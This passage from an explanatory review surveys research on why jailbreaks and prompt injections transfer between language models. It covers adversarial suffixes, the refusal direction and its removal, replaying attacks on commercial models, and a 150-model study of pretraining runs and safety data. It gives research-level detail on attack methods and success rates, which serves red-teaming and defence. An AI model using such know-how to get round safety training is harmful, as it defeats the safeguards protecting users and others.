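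The makers of the resistant models, Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, used preference optimisation, which rewards a model for replies that judges prefer over the alternatives. Many of the other models had only learned to imitate example answers. Meade and colleagues found that imitation taught models to refuse unsafe requests but did little to protect them from attack. They trained a copy of Llama 2's base model on answers from the finished Llama 2 chatbot, and the copy gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of ordinary unsafe requests, against 0% for the original chatbot. But the search broke the copy within its first few steps, while the original was slow and difficult to break.

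Meade and colleagues found that suffixes failed to transfer even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2. Attacking a resistant model directly was also unreliable, and three suffixes built on the larger version raised its rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 percentage points. Zou and colleagues had reported a suffix that worked on 84% of new requests to the smaller version. Both results can be true, because Meade and colleagues argued that the search fails in most runs and explicitly did not rule out transferable suffixes. They tested only one attack method, stopped each search after 24 hours, and used a different automated judge of harm from Zou and colleagues.

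These results weaken the claim that one string can jailbreak language models in general. They also make transfer weaker evidence of a common flaw, because suffixes built on one model transferred mostly to models that were easy to jailbreak anyway. But on those models the suffixes were universal across requests, since those built using 25 requests worked about as well on new requests about quite different subjects.

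Even a small change to a model can stop a suffix from working. In *Snare* (2026), a paper on defences, suffixes that worked well on three families of models never worked on copies trained further with LoRA, a light form of extra training. Suffixes can also transfer less well when they fit their source closely. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that on the open model Mistral-7B, suffixes that closely fitted their own request worked on other requests 46.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for suffixes with a poorer fit. Like the single-network flaws that Nakkiran found in image classifiers, a closely fitted suffix probably exploits details found only in its source.

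### The refusal direction

Ball and colleagues looked inside models for what makes a suffix transfer. They relied on a finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues that a model's tendency to refuse depends heavily on one direction in its representations. To find this refusal direction, researchers average the model's representations of many harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\text{harmful}} \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

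Each $a$ is the list of numbers at one chosen layer of the model when it reaches the end of a request. Adding $v$ to $a$ for a harmless request makes the model refuse it, and subtracting $v$ from $a$ for a harmful request makes refusal less likely.

Ball and colleagues used four open models, Qwen 2.5, Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3.2. For each model, they generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 in all, and tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not built for. That gave 990,000 trials per model. If $a$ is the representation of a request and $a'$ its representation with a suffix added, they measured three quantities:

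- **Refusal connectivity**, $a \cdot v$, is how far the bare request already lies along the refusal direction.
- **Suffix push**, $a \cdot v - a' \cdot v$, is how far the suffix moves the request back along that direction.
- **Orthogonal shift** is the size of the suffix's remaining effect, the movement at right angles to $v$.

For example, suppose a representation had only two numbers and $v$ was $(1, 0)$. If a suffix moved a request from $(5, 1)$ to $(2, 5)$, the refusal connectivity would be 5, the push 3 and the orthogonal shift 4.

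The table shows how strongly each quantity predicted success when the researchers considered all three together. Each figure is the change in the log-odds of success when that quantity rises by one standard deviation.

| Quantity | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
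| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

Suffix push had the largest effect on every model except Vicuna. On Qwen, its coefficient of 3.05 multiplies the odds of success by about 21, which would raise a 5% chance to about 53%. The three quantities and their interactions accounted for 69% of the variation in success on Qwen but only 19% on Llama 3.2.

The similarity in meaning between two requests mattered much less to whether a suffix built for one worked on the other. It explained at most 4.8% of the variation, and usually under 1%. Some suffixes failed on the request they were built for but worked on others. Suffixes seem to act mainly on the refusal and not on the subject of the request, which helps explain how a suffix can be universal. Similarly, one fixed pattern shifted the linear image classifier's score on every picture.

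The push away from the refusal direction may partly be a result of a suffix's success, though, because a suffix that stops a model from refusing will almost inevitably produce that push, however it works. Ball and colleagues therefore tried two interventions. Suffixes built to produce a larger push succeeded 2.1% of the time on Llama 3.2, up from 1.4%. When they reworded requests to change their refusal connectivity, success moved in the expected direction, but the correlations were weak (−0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2). The refusal direction is probably part of the cause, but other factors may matter a lot too.

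A suffix can transfer between models with different refusal directions, as long as it moves each model's representation away from that model's own refusal direction. Ball and colleagues found some support for this when they tried suffixes from Llama 3.2 on Qwen, where push and connectivity again predicted success. Transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2 succeeded too rarely to analyse.

### From harder models to easier ones

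Suffixes from a strictly trained model worked better on a laxer one than the reverse, and attacks in ordinary language show the same pattern. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) found attacks on each of four open models and replayed them on the other three. A replay counted as a success if an automated judge scored the answer's harm at 4 or 5 out of 5. The models below are ordered from easiest to hardest to break, by their average across all the attack methods in the study.

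| Attacks found on | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss 20B | gpt-oss 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | – | 64% | 16% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | – | 8% | 6% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 82% | 70% | – | 24% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 70% | 46% | 72% | – |

Most of these results would follow if each attack had a strength and each model a resistance. An attack that beat a resistant model would then beat every less resistant one, while an attack that beat a weak model would often fail on more resistant ones. The models would need no flaw in common beyond imperfect safety training. In the table, every transfer to an easier model succeeded at least 46% of the time, and every transfer to a harder one at most 24% of the time, apart from Qwen to Llama.

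The ladder doesn't explain all of the transfer, though. Attacks found on gpt-oss 120B worked better on the smaller gpt-oss model than on Llama, even though Llama is easier to attack. Attacks found on the smaller model were also by far the most successful against gpt-oss 120B. OpenAI made both gpt-oss models, so the extra transfer probably reflects something they share. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on a large public competition, found that attacks that beat robust models tended to work on weaker ones, and that models from one developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had similar weak points.

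### Transfer to commercial models in 2026

How well attacks transfer to commercial models now depends heavily on which company made the model. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues took the 40 attacks that had drawn the most harmful answers from gpt-oss 120B and replayed them unchanged on five commercial models. The attacks succeeded 90% of the time on GPT-4o mini, 70% on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus refused 26 of the 40 outright and Sonnet refused 25, while the other three models refused at most four each.

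The researchers attribute this to a difference in safety training, since the larger Claude model did hardly better than the smaller one. It may also matter that the same company made gpt-oss and the GPT models, although that can't explain the 70% on Gemini. Some of the measured success was probably unrelated to the attacks' framing. When the final request of each attack was sent alone, gpt-oss 120B gave a near-complete harmful answer 48% of the time. It never did so for the plain benchmark requests, so rewording them accounted for part of the success. The judge that scored the answers was also gpt-oss 120B.

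Claude models were also the most resistant to a second set of attacks, but this time the attacks succeeded more often on Gemini models than on GPT models. *JailBound* (2026) reports that attacks developed on a single open Qwen model transferred to all three families, with average success rates of 17.5% to 24.2% on three Claude models, 29.5% to 36.3% on three GPT models and 36.2% to 47.5% on three Gemini models. Newer models were not always safer. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate of the nine models, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest of the three Gemini models. All nine are older than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for those two models in its fixed set of attacks.

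Transfer rates are lower for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material such as an email or web page so that an AI agent carries them out. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) used a small Qwen model to build nonsense strings. The strings succeeded about 25% to 36% of the time within the Qwen family, up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and under 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, GPT-5 was hard to attack even without transfer. Readable injections that an automated attacker refined against it worked only about 5% of the time.

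Low transfer to a commercial product is also ambiguous evidence about the model inside it, because a filter could hide a flaw that the model still shares with others. A company may screen inputs and outputs or patch attacks that have become public, as Meade and colleagues pointed out when they decided not to draw conclusions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Does readable language carry further than nonsense?

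A nonsense string would only puzzle a person, so if attacks on language models have a human counterpart, it is more likely to be a readable one. In the 2026 figures, the 40 attacks in ordinary language had a 70% success rate on GPT-5, compared with under 2% for nonsense strings. These results are hard to compare directly because the two experiments used different source models, and the goal was to get forbidden answers in one and to hijack an agent in the other.

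*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports that an attack designed to keep its meaning coherent succeeded 18.67% of the time on GPT-5, while competing attacks never succeeded. Because the comparison is between whole methods, readability may not be the reason for the gap. Hofer and colleagues also got better results from readable attacks than from nonsense ones on a small Qwen model, 45.2% against 24.1%. They attributed the gap to instability in the search for nonsense strings. Both attacks targeted that model directly, so the result is weak evidence about transfer.

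Zou and colleagues noticed that their otherwise nonsensical suffixes often contained fragments that made sense as instructions, and that this seemed more common when a suffix had to work on several requests and several models. The observation was anecdotal, but it is what one would expect if ordinary meaning is what models have most in common. A suffix that has to work on every model can't rely on gibberish that exploits one model's quirks, so it needs something that every model understands.

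Triggers that look like nonsense to people may also, in effect, be meaningful text to a model. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) proposes this hypothesis and reports that GPT-2 represented nonsensical triggers much as it represented the meaningful, offensive text they were built to elicit. If other models read a trigger the same way, it would transfer, but the paper left transfer as an open problem.

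Filters could be a simpler explanation for the gap. Gibberish is very improbable text, so a simple check can catch it, and a nonsense string may fail on a commercial product only because a filter blocks it.

A readable jailbreak doesn't necessarily transfer between models. In tests by Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, handwritten jailbreaks worked on up to 100% of requests to Qwen3 8B but only 8% on gpt-oss 120B. However, the strategy behind an attack can transfer more widely than its exact wording. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. The organisers also released 95 attacks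 that had worked on a Qwen model but on none of the closed commercial models.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the widely successful strategies exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions. An agent receives its user's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text, and must work out which parts to obey. This problem arises from the agent's task and design, so models could share it even if they had learned from different data. The competition can't show how much of the transfer has this cause, because contestants could adapt attacks that worked on one model for use on another.

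## A comparison of 20 language models: does similarity predict shared jailbreaks?

If jailbreaks transfer because models share a weakness, the models that are most alike internally should be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open models: seven Llama models from Meta, seven Gemma models from Google and six Qwen models from Alibaba. The smallest had 500 million weights and the largest 70 billion.

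The study combined 33 published jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts. Every model answered each prompt ten times, for a total of about two million replies. Another language model scored each reply from 0 (safe or useless) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). A single reply per prompt would have been misleading, because for nearly one prompt in five the scores of the ten replies ranged all the way from 0 to 1.

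On the source model, a prompt's strength was the average of its ten scores. On the target model, the prompt counted as successful if its best reply scored at least 0.5. This is a low bar, since a prompt that gets a harmful answer one time in ten would clear it about 65% of the time.

### Which prompts are neighbours?

Nobody can compare two models' representations number by number, because the lists have different lengths and their positions have no common meaning. Angell and colleagues compared neighbours instead. They gave each model the same 10,000 harmless prompts, recorded its representation of each one at a layer 80% of the way through the network, and found the 100 prompts whose representations were closest. If $G_A$ is the set of all links from a prompt to its neighbours in model A, and $G_B$ the same for model B, then

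$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

Here is an invented example with four prompts and one neighbour each.

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model A | Nearest neighbour in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Cover letter | Thank-you note | Thank-you note |
| Thank-you note | Cover letter | Cake recipe |

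The models share three of five distinct links in total, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. In general, two models that share a fraction $p$ of their neighbours have a similarity of $p/(2-p)$. Real pairs rarely scored above 0.5, the score for sharing two thirds of their neighbours. Unrelated representations would share only about one neighbour in 100.

Angell and colleagues measured similarity on harmless prompts so that the measure would not just reflect whether two models refuse the same things. But they chose the 80% layer because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the relation between similarity and transfer look a little stronger than it is.

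### What the scores showed

They measured transfer with AUROC, a standard score for how well one quantity predicts a yes-or-no outcome. Here it is the probability that a random prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a random prompt that failed on the target. For example, if three prompts succeed on the target, with source strengths of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, and two fail, with strengths of 0.3 and 0, the success is stronger in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5.

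Angell and colleagues averaged jailbreak transfer in both directions for each pair of the 20 models, which gave 190 results. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer. Transfer varied a lot among dissimilar pairs, and was as strong in some of them as in similar pairs. High similarity therefore looked sufficient but not necessary for strong transfer in this sample.

The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights, which the researchers took as a sign that it strengthens with model size. However, only six of the models are that large, which gives 15 pairs, and three of the six are versions of the 70-billion-weight Llama.

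A high AUROC also doesn't mean that many jailbreaks transfer. If only 20 of the 10,329 prompts jailbroke the target, the AUROC could still be close to 1 if those 20 were the strongest on the source. And if some strategies work on nearly every model while others work on almost none, the AUROC will be well above 0.5 for any two models, even if they have little else in common. That could explain why some dissimilar pairs had high AUROCs. Differences in how strong the attacks were and how vulnerable the targets were also explained much of the transfer between Qwen, Llama and gpt-oss.

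In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, a later version of the study, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) also report that jailbreaks asking a model to play a character transferred far more often than jailbreaks written in cipher. They suggest that natural-language jailbreaks exploit what models share, while ciphers exploit the quirks of one model. This fits the weak evidence that readable attacks transfer better than nonsense. Another possible explanation is that these 20 models differ enormously in ability, and a model that can't decode a cipher can't answer the request hidden in it.

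### Making two models more alike

A correlation between similarity and transfer could come from a third factor, such as shared training data. Angell and colleagues therefore took three pairs of models from different families and used harmless data to make one model in each pair more like the other. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to about 59. In the other two it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Jailbreaks that were strong on the altered model then succeeded more often on its partner in all three pairs and at every strength threshold the researchers tried, for both the fixed set of prompts and new attacks.

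This is the best evidence in the study, because the altered model was never shown its partner's answers to harmful requests. The partner did not change and the set of prompts was fixed, so transfer could rise only if different prompts became strong on the altered model and those prompts worked better on the partner. The altered model seems to have acquired some of its partner's weaknesses along with its harmless behavior.

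The extra training could also have produced this result by making the altered model harder to break. Only the most powerful jailbreaks would then still count as strong on it, and those would do better against any target. Testing the same jailbreaks on a third, unrelated model would distinguish the two explanations. The timing is also slightly awkward, since similarity jumped early in the training and then levelled off, while transfer followed a different curve. Angell and colleagues attribute this to measuring similarity at only one layer. In the 2025 version they wrote that similarity "causally improves" transfer. They changed this to "systematically increases" in the 2026 abstract, which seems closer to what they showed.

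The correlation does not hold everywhere. *AnchorRep*, a defence paper, compares about a dozen models from three families, using optimised suffixes as the attack. Its main similarity measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among all prompts, not only the nearest neighbours. Within a family, attacks transferred much more between more similar models, with a rank correlation of +0.91. Across families, they transferred slightly less between more similar models, with a correlation of −0.34. Three other measures showed the same reversal, with correlations between −0.30 and −0.69 across families.

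This is probably because targets differ so much in how easy they are to attack. Before the defence, suffixes from most other models succeeded about 34% of the time on Mistral-7B and at most 6% on the four other models that the researchers later defended. Suffixes from nearly any model will transfer to a target like Mistral, whether or not the two models are similar. The comparison covers one type of attack and leaves out some outlying models, so it doesn't refute Angell and colleagues, whose prompts were more varied. But the two studies disagree about transfer across model families, which an argument for a weakness common to all minds would need.

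The defence makes a model's representations of harmful requests less like those of another model, and on Mistral it cut transfer from 36% to about 1%. Transfer also fell to zero in a version of the training that left out the step that pushes the representations apart, so that step wasn't needed to stop the transfer. The step was still useful, because the version without it refused many more borderline but harmless requests.

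### Are large models converging?

Angell and colleagues took their neighbour measure from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues put forward in 2024. The hypothesis holds that as models grow more capable, their representations become more alike, even if they learned from different data or from pictures instead of text, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. If that is true and similarity drives transfer, jailbreaks should transfer more easily as models improve, even between models from companies that share nothing.

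The main challenge came from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), which identified two ways bigger models can look more alike without being so. Bigger models represent each input as a longer list of numbers, and measures such as CKA give unrelated representations a positive score when the lists are long compared with the number of test inputs. Bigger models also have more layers, and researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 such pairs, any of which could match well by chance.

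Their correction is to shuffle the data. If the test compares a language model's representation of captions with a vision model's representation of photographs, they shuffle which caption belongs to which photograph, recompute the score many times, and note the value $\tau$ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. With a maximum score of 1, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

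A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 shrinks to 0.14. When the reported score is the best match among many layers, they also pick the best match after shuffling, to account for high scores that arise by chance when searching many layers.

Gröger and colleagues tested this correction on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before correction and 0.45 after, and they concluded that the trend had largely gone. The correlation for agreement about neighbours stayed at about 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which items were close together, but not on how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues called this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

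The argument has since moved on in several directions:

- Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that correcting the best score across layers can itself remove the trend, so they regard convergence in overall structure as an open question.
- According to *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), CKA was higher between untrained models (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612). Some of the similarity would then come from the common design and not from learning about the world, although CKA is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable without correction.
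- *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but sees no consensus on what models are converging towards.

This is fairly good news for the jailbreak study, which used the kind of measure that survived the correction and compared models at one fixed depth instead of searching for the best layer in each pair. But agreement about which texts are neighbours is a weak reason to expect shared flaws. Two models that both place a bread recipe next to a cake recipe are both correct. They could agree on thousands of such cases and still make quite different mistakes, so it makes sense to compare the mistakes directly.

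### Do better models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses published answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture.

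More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even after allowing for company and architecture. On the first leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. For two models each one standard deviation above average, the figure is about 74%.

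Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models using a stricter measure. Good models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{chance}}}{1 - c_{\text{chance}}}$$

For instance, two unrelated models that each get 90% of ten-option questions right would give the same answer about 81% of the time. If they actually agree 90% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 0.47. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option. Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one only with models in its band from other developers. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which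 was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

Both studies calculate chance agreement by assuming that every wrong answer is equally likely. But real test questions contain tempting wrong answers, and people would fall for many of the same ones. Errors in the answer key are a worse problem, because good models will give the same correct answers to those questions and be marked wrong. If 20 official answers in a test are mistaken, they would make up about a fifth of the errors of a model that misses 100 questions, but half the errors of one that misses 40. This could produce some of the rise in agreement with accuracy, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because even the weaker models agreed far more often than chance.

 

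Answering a quiz question wrongly is also a different failure from complying with a jailbreak. More capable models may well make factual mistakes that are more alike and still resist more of the same attacks, because resistance depends heavily on safety training.

### How many independent models?

The 20 models in the jailbreak study come from three developers, and 57 of the 190 pairs are from the same family. Angell and colleagues note that the smaller models in a family often learned from a larger one or from the same data. Models in the same family would then have similar representations and similar weak points because of their common history, even if the similar representations did not cause the shared weak points. The other 133 pairs cover only three combinations of families (Llama with Gemma, Llama with Qwen, and Gemma with Qwen), so they are far from 133 independent tests.

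Different developers are not fully independent either. All 20 models handle only text and have the same general design. Developers also train on much of the same web text and sometimes on one another's outputs, as Vicuna's makers did with ChatGPT's answers. *AnchorRep* cites a 2025 study by Zeyu Michael Li and colleagues as showing that overlap in training data drives both similarity and transfer. If that is right, the models' common weaknesses may come more from shared data than from similar representations.

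Models from different developers can be related in ways that outsiders cannot see. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions on one leaderboard, or roughly 3,100 questions, and chose the same wrong answer on all but about four of them (99.87%). The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models, but it is very hard to believe that they are unrelated. Comparing only models from different developers, as Goel and colleagues did, would not exclude a pair like this.

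Even if today's language models have no hidden links to one another, they may be a narrow sample of possible minds. Wenger and Kenett (2025) found that language models' answers to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's answers do.

Sharing a pretraining run can matter a great deal. Chang and colleagues found that the vulnerability profiles of two models from the same pretraining run correlated at 0.984, compared with 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data. To distinguish inherited weaknesses from ones that models develop independently, researchers need models whose whole training history they control.

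## An experiment with 150 language models: data or training run?

In October 2026, Chang and colleagues published results for 150 small language models whose training histories they knew in detail. They compared copies of one pretraining run, separate runs on the same data, and models trained on different text. The models trained on different text shared nearly as many weak points as the separate runs on the same data.

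### The design

The base models came from DataDecide, a public collection built for comparing pretraining data. It covers 25 data recipes, each a body of text with its own sources and filters. For each recipe, it includes three models of 1 billion weights that differ only in their pretraining seed, which sets the starting weights and text order. Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 base models the same post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples. They call two models from the same pretraining run "MZ twins", after identical (monozygotic) twins.

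They then gave all 150 models 3,212 public jailbreak prompts. Of these, 2,000 came from a collection called WildJailbreak. The other 1,212 each placed one of 300 harmful requests inside one of 91 reusable, human-written jailbreak templates. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, for about 9.6 million replies, and an automated judge marked which replies were refusals. The share of replies that were not refusals measures how often a prompt works on a model, and a model's vulnerability profile is the list of these shares for all the prompts.

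Two profiles have a correlation close to 1 if the same prompts work best, and the same prompts work worst, on both models. One model may give way more often than the other overall without lowering the correlation. Chance does lower it, however. A prompt that works half the time will often score 40% or 60% in 20 tries, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. To correct for this, the researchers split each model's replies to each prompt into two halves, measured how well the halves agreed, and converted the result into a reliability $\rho$ for the full 20 replies. The corrected correlation between models $a$ and $b$ is

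$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

In one set of twins, for example, the raw correlation averaged 0.930 and the reliabilities were about 0.945, which gives a corrected correlation of about 0.984.

### Shared prompts and shared ancestry

The table compares pairs of models by what they have in common. A prompt counts as reliable on a model if it works at least 90% of the time. The last column shows how often a template that beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points in success rate on one model did worse than it on the paired model.

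| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Reliable prompt is also reliable on partner | Template's lead reversed on partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

In all 25 recipes, twins had the highest correlation and models from different recipes had the lowest. The correlation was 0.173 lower for models that shared a recipe but not a training run than for twins, and only another 0.032 lower for models that shared neither.

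If we assume that each profile is the sum of independent parts, one common to all 150 models and the others added by the recipe, the run and the order of the post-training examples, we can estimate how much each part contributes. The correlation between two models is then the share of the variation that comes from the parts they have in common. On this assumption, about 78% of the variation in a profile is common to all the models, 3% comes from the recipe, 17% from the run and 2% from the post-training order.

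These figures support two different conclusions. The 78% is evidence for one of them, that models have common weaknesses. Chang and colleagues' figures imply that a random prompt is reliable on a given model about 22% of the time. That rises to 60.9% if the prompt is reliable on a model from another run of the same recipe. Across the twelve models trained on the researchers' main recipe, 151 prompts (4.7%) were reliable on all of them, and another 215 never worked more than one time in ten on any.

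Only about 0.4% of prompts were reliable on all 150 models, but this test is extremely strict. A prompt that truly worked 95% of the time on every model would have about a 92% chance of at least 18 successes out of 20 on any one model, and almost no chance of doing that on all 150. The correlations are therefore a better guide to how much the models share.

Most of what the models did not all share was specific to a single training run, which gives some support to doubts that jailbreaks reveal much about models in general. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on another run of the same recipe in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% for twins. That is far above the roughly 1% expected by chance with 91 templates, but a tester who found the strongest attack on one model would usually be wrong to assume it was also the strongest on another run of the same recipe.

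The profile is distinctive enough to identify the training run a model came from. The researchers took one model from each of the 75 runs and tried to find the other model from the same run by picking the most similar profile among the 75 remaining models. They picked the right one every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 random prompts. The same method picked the right data recipe for a run it had not seen in 24 of 50 cases, where chance would give two. So the recipe also affects which prompts work, but much less than the run does.

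Separate runs agree partly because some templates are stronger than others and some requests are easier to refuse. These differences also explained much of the transfer between Qwen, Llama and gpt-oss models. Chang and colleagues estimated the effect of each template and each request and subtracted both, leaving only whether a particular template worked unusually well with a particular request. Twins still correlated at 0.946 on what remained, but models from separate runs of one recipe correlated at 0.421 and models from different recipes at 0.365. General differences between templates and between requests therefore explain much of the agreement between separate runs, but not all of it.

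### How often a model gives way

The data recipe matters more to how often adversarial prompts work on a model than to which prompts work. When Chang and colleagues compared average success rates across models, the recipe accounted for 49% of the variation, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training order for 19%. These shares are rough estimates, with a plausible range of 12% to 70% for the recipe. With a different automated judge, the recipe's share fell to 23% and the pretraining run's rose to 49%.

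Comparing two recipes by testing one model from each is therefore risky. This gives the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models from each recipe.

### Repeating a run with the same seed

The seed alone does not explain the difference between runs. The researchers repeated one pretraining run twice from scratch, with the same seed, data, code and starting weights. By the end of training, the first rerun's weights were 94% as far from the original's as those of runs with different seeds are from one another. In a separate check, runs that started identically already differed after the first training step, probably because graphics processors do not always add numbers in the same order and so round them differently.

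Models built from these same-seed runs correlated at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.814 for different-seed runs of the same recipe and 0.985 for twins. Repeating the seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between different-seed runs and twins. In two partial reruns, the researchers combined the starting weights of one original run with the data order of another. Models that shared only the starting weights correlated at 0.822, as did models that shared only the data order, while models that shared neither correlated at 0.823.

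So twins agree because they inherit the same finished network, and neither the seed nor the list of training ingredients is enough to reproduce it. A company that repeated its training as exactly as it could would probably still get a model with partly different weaknesses. This would make it harder to predict a model's jailbreaks from a description of its training.

### Different refusal directions, a similar mechanism

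Models from different runs also differed internally, though less than it first appears. Chang and colleagues found the refusal direction of each of the twelve models built on the main recipe. These directions were almost parallel for twins, with a cosine of 0.947 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), but nearly perpendicular for models from different runs, with a cosine of −0.021.

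But two networks could use the same arrangement in different coordinates. To test this, the researchers fitted a map between the two models' representations of the same instructions and used it to rotate the refusal direction of the model from one training run. They then removed the rotated direction from the other model, so that no layer could write to it. If the models were organised in unrelated ways, this should have had no effect.

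Removing the borrowed direction, after rotation, raised the model's rate of answering plain harmful requests by 90% as much, on average, as removing the model's own refusal direction did. Without the rotation, the borrowed direction had almost no effect. The rotation may depend heavily on the fixed formatting text that surrounds every request, since in some models a rotation fitted without that text matched the directions much less well. Even so, this is good evidence that separate runs develop a similar mechanism for refusing, which an attacker with access to the weights could disable in the same way. A single fixed edit would not work on all the models, because each needs its own rotation.

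Another test showed where about half of the difference between runs comes from. The researchers measured how far each prompt's representation lay along the refusal direction in one model, then adjusted a model from another run to match. This raised the correlation between the two models' vulnerability profiles 49% of the way from the usual level for separate runs to the level for twins. When they assigned the values to the wrong prompts, the profiles moved further apart. Roughly speaking, separate runs refuse by the same means but differ in how strongly each prompt sets off refusal.

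### What the safety training contributes

All 150 models learned to refuse from the same safety examples, so the 78% they have in common could come from those examples rather than from anything models share in general. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in the first stage of post-training with the same number from other public collections, then retrained the chat models for the main recipe. They left the second stage, preference optimisation, unchanged.

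| Pair of models (all from the main recipe) | All prompts | WildJailbreak prompts | Human-written templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same safety data, different run | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Different safety data, same run | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Different safety data, different run | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

The new safety data changed the profile more than a new pretraining run did, and cut the average rate of giving way from 49% to 25%. The main experiment's finding that data hardly mattered therefore applies only to pretraining data. Safety data can matter a great deal, and much of the 78% seems to reflect the shared safety examples.

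The effect was concentrated in the WildJailbreak prompts. The original safety data included WildJailbreak examples, so the original models had trained on similar prompts. On the human-written templates, two models from the same run with different safety data were slightly more alike than two models from different runs with the same safety data. Even when both the run and the safety data differed, the correlation on these templates was 0.684. This is the experiment's best sign of a weakness that does not depend on particular safety data or a particular run, although these models still shared a pretraining recipe, an architecture and the second stage of post-training.

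The result also suggests that how well jailbreaks transfer between products built on the same open base model depends on the safety data. If two developers adapt the model with similar safety data, almost any jailbreak that works on one product should work on the other. The correlation in this experiment was only 0.558 when the safety data differed.

### How far the result reaches

The models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the experiment can't show whether larger ones would agree more. Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison on one recipe with models of 150 million and 300 million weights. Separate runs correlated at 0.784 and 0.770 respectively, compared with 0.814 at 1 billion, so agreement showed no clear trend with size. The comparison of 20 language models found signs that internal similarity predicts shared jailbreaks better in larger models, and if large models converge, their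 separate runs might share more weak points. Testing this would require several full pretraining runs of a large model, which few groups can afford.

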